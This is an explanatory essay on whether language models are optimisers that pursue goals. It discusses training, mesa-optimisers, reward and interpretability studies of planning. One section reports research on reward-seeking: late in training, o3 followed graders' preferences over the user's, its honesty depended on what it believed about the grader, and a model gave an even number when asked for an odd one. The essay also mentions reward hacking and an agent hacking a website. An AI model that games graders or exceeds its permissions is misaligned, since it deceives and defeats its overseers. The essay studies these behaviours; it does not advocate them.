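# Whether language models are optimisers that seek goals, compared with human problem-solving

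## The claim and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do programs that write software or carry out research with little supervision. People who agree that these systems solve problems disagree about what the solving consists of. One common view is that it is only optimisation. On this view, training minimises a number, and the finished model then pursues whatever goal it is given by the shortest route it can find, whereas a person first comes to understand the problem.

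The philosopher Sasha Mudd defended a related view in an October 2026 essay in *Aeon*. According to Neely's *Boards ask how a model performs* (2026), Mudd traces much of the AI field back to David Hume, who held that reason finds the means to ends it did not set. On this account, a system built on Hume's view is judged by how well it optimises goals that somebody else supplied, and Immanuel Kant's question of whether the end is worth pursuing is left out. Neely, who advises companies, applies the point to business metrics, arguing that each one becomes a strategic decision "the moment a system pursues it relentlessly". Downes's commentary, *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation* (2026), which shares the essay's title, praises Mudd's account of the two philosophers but disagrees with the argument based on it, and adds that Hume also allowed for a moral sense. The idea of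 the shortcut appears in a column Mudd wrote for *Prospect*, which warns against "a merely instrumental view of intelligence", but there it is users who take the shortcut, by letting AI spare them the work of figuring something out.

Other writers use games as examples. *AI Can Win a Game, but It Doesn't Know How to Play* (O'Reilly and Claude, 2026), whose second author is Anthropic's language model, starts from a remark that Rob Flickenger made while showing off a game he had created with AI. Lantz had already argued in *how to play a game* that Go programs are "stuck inside the game", superb at choosing moves but with no concept of what winning and losing are.

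Norman Lewis's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (spiked, 2026) responds to news reports that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian health-service website. Lewis denies that any machine has yet demonstrated understanding, desire or intention. He says the "goals" people ascribe to AI are "merely specified 'success conditions' created by software engineers".

These writers do not share one position, and none of them sets out the whole argument step by step. Put together from its parts, it has five premises:

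1. Developers make a language model by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text.
2. So the model is itself an optimiser, a process that searches among possibilities for those that score well on some objective.
3. Given a stated goal, the model takes the shortest path to satisfying it.
4. Taking the shortest path to a stated goal is not understanding the problem.
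5. People solve problems by understanding them.

From these it is supposed to follow that models and people solve problems in fundamentally different ways.

The argument's premises depend on one another less than they seem to. Someone could hold, roughly as Lewis does, that models lack understanding and also pursue nothing, which doesn't support the claim that they are relentless optimisers. Someone could also grant that a model is an optimiser but deny that it takes the shortest path to the *stated* goal, since it might be optimising for something else. The premise about people is a psychological claim that could be false, or true only some of the time, regardless of what happens inside a neural network.

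### How training produces a predictor

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, usually whole words and fragments of words. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trains a language model on the 15 puzzle, a sliding-tile game in which the player puts fifteen numbered tiles in order on a four-by-four grid. The vocabulary has only 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop that marks the puzzle as solved. A "sentence" begins with 16 tokens giving the starting board, and each token after that stands for the tile that slides into the gap. Predicting the next token then means predicting the next move, and if the model's predictions reliably end in a solved board, one could argue that it has learned to solve the puzzle.

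The network is a mathematical function that takes in a sequence of tokens and gives, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability of it coming next. The weights, which are adjustable numbers, determine how the function computes these probabilities, and large models have billions of them. One run of the function is called a forward pass. To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the function again.

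Training needs a measure of how good the probabilities are. The standard one is cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is

loss = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The unit is the nat, from the natural logarithm. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 nats. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so confident mistakes are expensive. For a long text, developers average the loss over all the tokens.

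In Bhatia's puzzle language, a model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over 17 tokens, for a loss of ln 17, or 2.83 nats, per prediction. A model that has learned the rules but no strategy guesses evenly among the legal moves. Its loss is 0.69 nats when the empty square is in a corner, where two tiles can move, and 1.39 nats when it is in the middle of the board, where four can. To get a lower loss, the model has to learn something about which legal move the recorded solutions make.

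Manning's *How does GPT Learn?*, a chapter overview from a textbook on language models, explains that training uses a logarithm instead of a count of correct predictions because a usable loss has to be smooth. If a slight change in a weight raises the probability of the right token from 0.30 to 0.31, the count will usually stay the same and give training no signal, but the cross-entropy loss drops from 1.20 to 1.17.

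Gradient descent is the procedure that exploits this smoothness. For every weight, it works out how the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

A toy model has a single weight *w* and gives the correct token the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). At *w* = 0, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss there is −0.5, so with a step size of 1 the weight moves to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. A second step brings the weight to about 0.88, the probability to 0.71 and the loss to 0.35. Real training adjusts billions of weights at once in this way, using small random batches of text. As Manning notes, the procedure is greedy and local, and is not guaranteed to find the best weights overall.

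Pretraining uses gradient descent to train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. No one has to label the text, because each word after the first in a sentence is the correct answer to a separate prediction from the words before it.

### Two things that "minimise" can refer to

The step from premise 1 to premise 2 looks weaker than the word "so" implies. Developers do make the model by minimising a loss, but the training process, rather than the model, does the minimising. In the toy example, the update rule compared directions and selected the one that lowered the loss. The final weight, 0.88, is just a number in a formula and does no comparing.

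A trained model's weights do not change when someone asks it a question. The model is also not minimising its training loss, because computing that loss requires a recorded next token to compare with the model's prediction, and a new conversation doesn't have one.

Lantz uses, for a different purpose, the comparison of a card printed with instructions for the optimal way to play blackjack. Somebody had to search for those instructions by working out which move pays best against which hand. The card only pairs situations with the moves that search found, and does no searching itself. Inferring that a model optimises because something optimised it is like inferring that the card does probability theory.

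The comparison shows that the inference is invalid, but not that its conclusion is false. A function with billions of weights can compute far more than a card can list, and it might compute a search. Researchers call a trained model that runs such a search when it is used a "mesa-optimiser", or learned optimiser. Whether a given language model is one depends on what happens inside it, and its training history alone cannot settle the question.

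Lantz's main example is KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level but loses to a trick that amateurs can copy. Lantz regards it as a very complex strategy card. But KataGo also searches as it plays, looking ahead through possible sequences of moves and favouring those it rates as likely to win. It therefore counts as an optimiser under premise 2, and it still kept losing to the same trick until its developers noticed and started working on a fix. If Lantz is right that KataGo lacked any view of the game from outside, that lack had little to do with whether it was optimising.

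### Training after pretraining

After pretraining, a language model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers then train it further, using various methods, to turn it into an assistant.

Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as several thousand requests paired with good replies. The loss is usually still cross-entropy, and the model is still learning to match examples.

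Reinforcement learning trains the model without example answers. The model writes a whole answer, and a scoring rule gives that answer a number, called the reward. The rule might be a test suite that checks whether a program runs correctly, or a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than usual and lowers it for the rest. The aim is to increase the expected reward, which is the average score over all the answers the model might give. According to lecture slides from the University of Illinois, reinforcement learning differs from learning by example in that it is slow, since the learner has to try many actions many times, but can find strategies "of which its teachers were unaware". The same lecture also covers reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose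 of the task. The two topics are related because nobody specifies the method, so training may produce either a brilliant method or a cheat.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning push a model in different directions. Suppose that 70 per cent of the texts in the training data continue a certain prompt with answer A, and 30 per cent with answer B. Pretraining favours matching these frequencies, because the average loss is lowest, at 0.61 nats, when the model gives A a probability of exactly 0.7. Raising that probability to 0.99 increases the average loss to 1.39 nats, because the loss is 4.61 nats every time B turns up. Now suppose instead that a scoring rule gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. A model that chooses A 70 per cent of the time gets an average reward of 0.7, and one that always chooses A gets 1, so reinforcement learning pushes towards always choosing A. If the rule rewarded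 B instead, it would push just as strongly towards B, however rare B was in the texts.

Whether premise 3, about shortest paths, holds seems to depend on the kind of training. If the recorded solutions to the 15 puzzle include unnecessary moves, a model with a low loss will make unnecessary moves too, because the cross-entropy formula doesn't include the number of moves. Reinforcement learning can favour short solutions, but only if the scoring rule does. With a reward of 1 for any solved board, a 40-move solution and a 90-move solution score the same. If the rule also subtracts 0.01 for each move, they score 0.60 and 0.10, and training strongly favours the shorter one.

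Manning's overview uses "loss/reward function" as a single term and describes next-token prediction as a process in which the model receives reward for resembling its training data. This is harmless as a first sketch, but it hides the distinction that matters most here, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The argument that a model "only produces plausible text" is about pretraining, while the argument that it "will do anything for a high score" is about reinforcement learning. Today's assistants have been through both, often with a penalty during reinforcement learning that limits how far the model moves from its starting point, so neither argument applies to them without further evidence.

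### Written reasoning and the agent loop

A single forward pass does a fixed amount of computation. Developers get around this limit by training models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so later passes can use earlier partial results. In these steps, a model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. When the training reward depends only on the final answer, as it often does, it shapes the intermediate steps indirectly, by reinforcing those that lead to answers that score well.

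An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the software stops it. The stated goal is usually text at the start of the input. It may not match the intended goal, which is what the person who wrote the text wanted.

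The loop also removes some limits that older descriptions of language models treat as fixed. Manning's example is a chatbot playing Twenty Questions. It is supposed to have an object in mind, but it has not chosen one and only makes its answers fit what it has already said. The overview attributes this to a model without external tools or memory. An agent can write "teapot" to a file before the first question and check the file before each answer.

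Premise 2 therefore needs a clearer subject than "the model". An agent might draft a program, run the tests, read the error messages and revise until every test passes. The whole system is then searching among possible programs for one that scores well, so it meets the definition of an optimiser, even if each forward pass inside it only predicts what a competent programmer would type next.

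## Being trained by an optimiser and being one

An agent that drafts programs and tests them until one passes is an optimiser in the loose sense used so far. The network inside the loop may or may not be one, depending on the exact definition, and two careful definitions classify even very simple machines differently.

### Two definitions of an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". An objective function is a rule that gives each candidate a score. The system must therefore contain both a way of generating candidates and the rule for ranking them.

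Under this definition, something that gets good results is an optimiser only if it runs a search. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the search was done by its designer, who considered which shapes would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what its makers or its training selected it for, from its goal, which is what the system itself searches for. Every trained network has a purpose, but it may have no goal. If it does have one, gradient descent selected that goal because it led to good scores during training, without anyone specifying it, and it may differ from the training objective outside training.

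Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation by behaviour. An optimising system is a physical system that tends to end up in a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. A tree qualifies because it keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. The definition doesn't require an explicit objective or a separate part of the system that does the optimising.

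Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (*x*² − 2)². At *x* = 1 the slope is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the next estimate is 1.004. Suppose someone overwrites the estimate with 5 while the program is running. The next step brings it down to 4.54, and after enough steps it still reaches 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if its data were overwritten like this. But the basin is smaller than Flint says. The essay allows any number as a starting estimate, but from −1 the program ends up at −1.414, where the formula is also zero.

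### Four cases

A map shows four towns, A, B, C and D. One route from A to D runs 4 km to B and then 5 km to D. Another runs 3 km to C and then 7 km to D.

A route-finding program adds up the two routes from A to D, 9 km via B and 10 km via C, and returns the shorter one. It is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it compares candidates using an explicit objective, total distance. Whether it meets Flint's definition depends on how it works. If it keeps revising a draft route until no change makes it shorter, it will recover when someone swaps in the longer route halfway through. If it checks each route once and remembers the best so far, it won't recover from a swap made after it has checked the route via B, and will return the longer route.

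A table of stored routes has a row that reads "A to D: via B". A device that looks up this row gives the same answer as the program without comparing routes, so it is not an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. By itself it isn't an optimising system by Flint's definition either, because it has no states that move towards a target. Now suppose the table gives the next turn towards D from every town, and a driverless car follows it. If the car takes a wrong turn and ends up in C, the row for C still directs it towards D. The car and table together reach D from every town despite disturbances, which is all that Flint requires, even though nothing in the car compares routes.

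A ball rolling into a valley also meets Flint's definition. If someone pushes it elsewhere on the slope, it still comes to rest at the bottom. It isn't an optimiser in the stricter sense, because it does not compare the bottom with anywhere else.

A language model might also answer "via B" when a user asks for the route. The stricter question would remain open, because the network may have compared 9 with 10 or reproduced a sentence from a travel forum. Flint says that a feed-forward network that identifies faces is not an optimising system, and the same seems true of a single forward pass of a language model. The computation runs once from input to output, so it cannot return to a target after a disturbance. Writing out long directions is different, because every token affects the next. One could insert a wrong turn into half-written directions and see whether the rest still leads to D.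 Some researchers study models as dynamical systems, and Flint's definition resembles the mathematics of those systems.

| System | Searches, using an explicit objective | Reaches its target despite disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Route-finding program | Yes | Depends on the algorithm |
| Table of stored routes | No | Not alone, but yes when a car follows it |
| Ball in a valley | No | Yes |
| Language model, one forward pass | The answer does not settle it | No |
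| Language model writing long directions | The answer does not settle it | Only if it recovers from a wrong turn |

Now suppose the road from B to D closes. A program with an updated map returns the route via C, while the table still sends the car to B. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, in that a ball with a robot that lifts it over barriers is a stronger optimising system than a ball alone. People who call language models relentless optimisers presumably mean that the models can find another way when the usual one is blocked. Internal search would explain this ability, so the stricter definition seems better for premise 2. But search might not be the only explanation. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

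### Direct search and learned habit

The contrast between the program and the table also exists in machine learning. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) uses "direct" for optimisation that works out the best response to a situation when the situation arises. Amortised optimisation uses a large set of examples to learn a function that maps situations to responses, and such a function is a learned habit. With *x* for the situation and *a* for a possible response:

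direct search: answer = the *a* that maximises score(*a*, *x*)

learned habit: answer = *f*(*x*), where training chose *f* to minimise the average loss on examples

Direct search maximises anew for every situation. A learned habit involves minimising only during training, and afterwards the system just evaluates *f*. "Amortised" means that a large initial amount of computation is spread over many uses. If a search takes one second per question, while a habit takes a million seconds to train and a thousandth of a second per question after that, the habit takes less total time after about a million questions.

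Extra computing power also improves search and habit in different ways. With unlimited computing power, a search finds the best answer, whereas a habit only gets closer to the pattern in its examples. Millidge imagines asking a model trained on internet text for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to align AI with human intentions. The data contains no such book, but it does contain people's guesses about what one might say, so better training leads to a better imitation of those guesses.

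On this account, pretraining produces habits, and so do the common kinds of reinforcement learning in which the system doesn't plan. This is the main argument against premise 2. When a prompt arrives, the network computes the function it learned in training, without working out which probabilities would give it the lowest loss.

For a single token, a model that outputs its best estimate is hard to tell apart from one that searches for the output with the lowest expected loss. If a model's best estimate is that answer A comes next with a probability of 0.7, then 0.7 is also the output with the lowest expected loss, so searching would change nothing. Over a longer text, the two would behave differently. A model that chose its words to keep its own loss low would make its text as predictable as possible, for instance by repeating one word for ever, whereas assistants write directions when users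 ask for them.

Training might still build a search into *f* if searching is the best way to get the right answers to some problem. Millidge doubts that current networks can easily hold a powerful search, since a forward pass has a fixed length and lacks the loops and branches of an ordinary search program. These limits don't rule one out. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a network designed to look ahead through a tree of possible actions as part of its normal computation, and suggest that training could in principle discover a similar algorithm. Researchers have since found some signs of search inside trained networks.

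Written reasoning makes search easier, and Millidge regards it as a very basic form of direct search. So a model can have a learned habit of searching. The Go program AlphaGo already combined learned habits with search by design, using a network to suggest promising moves and a search to look ahead from them. Millidge notes that people also use both, relying on habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have energy to spare.

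### The analogy with evolution

An optimiser can produce something that optimises for a different goal or does not optimise at all. Evolution is the best-known example. It selects organisms for reproductive success, but plants, according to Hubinger and colleagues, just carry out the routines that evolution selected. People do search for ways to get what they want, but they mostly want things other than more copies of their genes, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the analogy with evolution would not survive intense scrutiny.

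Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) uses the analogy between training and evolution to argue against the view that language models only predict tokens. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but people working on a maths problem are not thinking about either. Alexander argues that training for prediction likewise doesn't mean the inside of a network looks like a list of statistics about tokens. The essay cites Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts line breaks, a literal case of next-token prediction. The network represents quantities as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates the curves to compare them.

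Alexander concedes that the analogy is "slightly off" because it mixes up two levels. Evolution produced the brain's methods of learning, so evolution corresponds to the AI company. Next-token prediction corresponds to learning during a person's life, which, according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain does by predicting its next sensory input.

This correction matters more than Alexander suggests. Evolution can influence behaviour only through a genome that is much too small to specify a person's thoughts, which leaves people a lot of room to want other things. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce the output, so a model might fit its training objective much more closely than people fit evolution's. The corrected analogy avoids this problem only if predictive coding is broadly right about brains.

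The analogy also suggests that a mismatch is most likely to appear in conditions unlike those of training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, seeking doors and seeking red things earn the same reward. The agent's behaviour shows which of the two it learned only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red. People likewise depart furthest from evolution's objective in conditions unlike those in which they evolved, such as a world with contraception.

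Even so, the analogy, like the blackjack card, shows that premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, because the same selection process produced both plants, which follow routines, and people, who search. It doesn't settle Alexander's broader claim that the algorithms inside models and brains look like "good, normal thinking", because it shows only that training for prediction *can* produce reasoning, not that it has.

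### Reward as an instruction to the training process

The same mistaken inference is tempting for reinforcement learning, partly because "reward" sounds like something that a system would want. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward instead "chisels" ways of thinking into a network. The arithmetic supports this. In a simple version of the method,

change in weight = step size × (reward − average reward) × slope of ln(probability of the chosen answer)

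Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and answers A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)) and B otherwise. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. At *w* = 0 the average reward is 0.5. If the model answers A, then with a step size of 1 the weight changes by 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If it answers B, both factors are −0.5 and the change is again 0.25. Either way, the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The reward is a multiplier in the update, but the network never receives it as an input, and after training there is usually no reward.

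Turner gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for putting trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, such as recognising trash and picking it up. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having some. Turner claims that such training will generally not create a "reward optimizer", an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

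One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that the same argument would apply to evolution, which did not produce creatures that want genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as trash ending up in the can.

According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An obvious case is a system that predicts the reward from each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to methods without such planning. Language models are a harder problem for the argument, and Turner said from the start that the essay had not analysed how pretraining changes the starting point. A pretrained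 model has been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before it receives its first reward, so thoughts about them may occur early on, and training can strengthen these thoughts like any others.

The best evidence that this happens comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. They also described another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy used list comprehensions minus how often the second did. If the rates were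 80 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points, and the model would be following the graders' preference over the other authority's.

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at several stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. It tended to grow during training, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. In a test where the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise, the late version's honesty depended far more on its beliefs about the grader than the early version's did. The gap also grew, as it should if the measure works, when Redwood Research trained an open OpenAI model to reward-hack, rising from 33 points to 86 on list comprehensions.

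This is strong evidence against reading Turner as saying that reinforcement learning only strengthens ways of doing the task. It doesn't quite show a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, since code with either kind of loop can complete the task, and the researchers' measure also includes models that please the grader for some further purpose. In an example that comes closer, a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

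### Marks of the training objective

The training objective is still relevant to how a finished model behaves. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, used that objective to predict where models would fail. Like Alexander, they compare training with evolution, but to make the opposite point. Humans walk upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs, and get back pain as a result. Language models likewise do many kinds of tasks with a system built for next-word prediction, so traces of prediction should show up even where it doesn't help.

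One of their tests was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq". Decoding is purely mechanical, so it shouldn't matter whether the hidden sentence is a likely one. But a model with an imperfect grasp of the cipher has to weigh several candidates, and Bayes' rule implies that

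probability of an output given the input ∝ probability of the input given the output × probability of the output

Suppose a model is decoding the word "chanted", whose coded form differs by one letter from that of "changed". The model assigns the cipher text nine times the probability if the word is "chanted", but "changed" is a hundred times as common in sentences like that one. The odds are then 100 to 9 in favour of "changed". A decoder that applied the cipher without error would give "changed" zero probability, however common the word was.

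McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences from a news site. They made a less likely set by replacing some words with grammatical but improbable alternatives, and a very unlikely set by shuffling the words of those altered sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences and 13 per cent of the very unlikely ones. When the researchers changed one word of a likely sentence to something unexpected, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the expected word more often than they gave the unexpected word that was correct. For example, GPT-4 turned names that "were chanted for security reasons" into names that were "changed".

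How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common on the internet, and under 3 per cent for all other shifts. On one message with a shift of 10, it replied with "To be or not to be". Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, point out that ciphers are a good test of this because larger shifts take more steps, whether or not they are common. A shift of 2 should be easier than a shift of 13, but GPT-4 was much worse at it.

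These results suggest that the training objective has lasting effects on the model, but they are poor evidence that the model is pursuing that objective. If a text continues with the correct decoding, answering with Shakespeare incurs a very high loss. The errors look like a learned habit applied where examples were scarce. An optimiser that scored candidates by whether they decode correctly would not prefer the famous line. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do these tasks, and they did not test people under the same conditions.

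Those percentages are now out of date, but the pattern persisted in the first reasoning models. The same team tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024). It decoded 92 per cent of the most likely sentences and 47 per cent of the least likely. On most tasks it did about as well on rare versions as on common ones, but differences reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. Even where accuracy was almost equal, it sometimes needed many more tokens for the rare version. With acronyms, for instance, it scored 100 per cent using the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent using the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. These results fit the view that each kind of training has its own effects on how a model performs.

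Instructions can also compensate for missing practice. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating better task prompts. The method helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because the prompts explained what to do when the alphabet wraps round from Z to A. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al., 2026) tested whether models could reason in a cipher, which is harder than decoding one. Frontier models reasoned accurately in rot-13 but struggled with lesser-known ciphers, and their ability correlated with how common each cipher was in pretraining data.

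An agent can avoid the problem by writing a short program to do the decoding. The program moves every letter back by the same number of places, so it decodes a shuffled sentence as reliably as it decodes a news report. McCoy and colleagues found informally that a version of GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it ran code.

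## Signs of search and planning inside models

Reading a decoding program's code shows whether it searches, but it is harder to tell from a network's weights whether the network does. To be a learned optimiser, a network would have to represent possible outcomes, compare them, and produce its output because of that comparison. Researchers have found that several models represent possible outcomes and that these representations influence the output, but they have found much less evidence that the models compare the outcomes.

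### Reading activations and changing them

When a network processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations, which later layers take as input. Probing means training a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property from these activations. Researchers might record a model's activations at the end of the first line of many poems, note the word the model then used to end each second line, and train a probe on most of these pairs. If the probe can predict the last word of the second line in the remaining poems, the activations contained information about that word before the model wrote it.

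Decoding a future word from a model's activations doesn't show that the model used that information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, although the task requires no planning. In a rhyming poem, the activations at the end of a line encode the sound of its last word, and that sound alone narrows down how the next line will end. A decoded "plan" might therefore be a by-product of reading the first line.

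To test whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene by changing its activations while it runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another, for example from a poem whose first line ends in "fear" into one whose first line ends in "fright". In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers to the activations, usually the difference between two sets of average activations. Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (0, 4) after lines that rhyme with "sick" and (2, 1) after lines that rhyme with "pain". The difference is (2, −3). Adding 1.5 times this difference to activations of (0, 4) gives (3, −0.5). If the next line then ends in "rain", the model was using rhyme information at that point.

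Interventions can mislead too. A large enough change may disrupt the model, and a change made just before a word appears may simply force that word into the output. Careful researchers therefore also test random changes and vary where they intervene.

### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined both methods with tests of behaviour. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through square grids drawn with text symbols marking the walls, open squares, goal and current position. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model could see the whole grid, reasoned briefly in text and chose one move at a time. The researchers told it to use as few steps as possible. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids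 and compared its moves with the shortest routes, computed with a standard search algorithm.

The model did worse on larger grids and in mazes. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A model that had merely learned to prefer certain directions would presumably have done worse on some of the altered grids.

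In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key to open it. It reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still reached the goal in 99 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A third layout had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of these runs and reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent when there was no key on the grid.

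A search that scored routes only by length would never take a detour to collect a useless key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt may conflict with associations from training, since collecting a key usually means progress in a game. If so, these associations interfered with behaviour that otherwise followed the stated goal closely.

The researchers then trained probes to predict what was in each square of the grid from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. On grids 11 squares wide, a small neural network got 76 per cent of squares right and a simpler linear probe only 39 per cent, so the information was there but not in a simple form. The recovered maps nearly always included the goal and the model's own position, but spread each over several neighbouring squares, and they often missed walls. After the model had reasoned, the maps'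 accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

An imprecise map could explain some of the mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58 per cent were right on the recovered map, which would fit a model heading for a goal that it had placed slightly wrongly. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is suggestive, but two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so some wrong moves would be right on a slightly different map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the recovered maps, at about 87 per cent compared with 83 per cent.

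Probes also recovered some information about plans. The researchers trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves together, because a decoder that predicted them one by one could have built a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. Using activations from before the reasoning, the decoder got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five moves all right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 and 0.1 per cent for random guessing. After the reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5 per cent of the time but did worse than before on sequences of five moves or more. Reasoning seems to have made the next move clearer in the activations but the rest of the route less clear. Random guessing is a weak baseline for the longer sequences, though, because routes often repeat the same move, so a decoder that could recover only the first move could beat it by repeating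 that move.

Intervention gave weaker results than probing. Arghal and colleagues took grids 7 squares wide, moved the goal or the starting position so that a different move became best, and copied activations between the two versions. Replacing the activations of any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Replacing them in all layers at once did change it, either at the tokens for the grid or at those just before the answer. They infer that the relevant information is spread across layers. They may be right, but replacing all the activations for the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. The experiment confirms that the model uses the grid, but not that it uses the map and plan that the probes recovered.

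### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known causal evidence of planning in a language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" before writing the line.

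To find out, the researchers built a more readable copy of the model from 30 million "features", each of which tends to be active for one recognisable concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model then ended 70 per cent of the lines with the injected word. In the carrot poem, changing the features had an effect only when the researchers did it at the line break, several words before the rhyme.

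So Haiku represented possible endings in advance, and they shaped the line. It is less clear whether the model compared them. Two candidates were active together, but the researchers didn't find it drafting a line for each and scoring the results. The sound of "grab it" activated both words, and a learned habit of representing a rhyme first could produce the same pattern. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts, and they present their examples as its successes.

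Later experiments on open models show that results depend heavily on where researchers intervene. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, at the last word of the first line of a couplet. The rhyme changed in all of them, and so did some of the words before it. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B from "-ing" towards "-ight", a line that had ended "where true joy will sing" ended "bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the missing word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words had helped set up that rhyme. Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning a universal mechanism.

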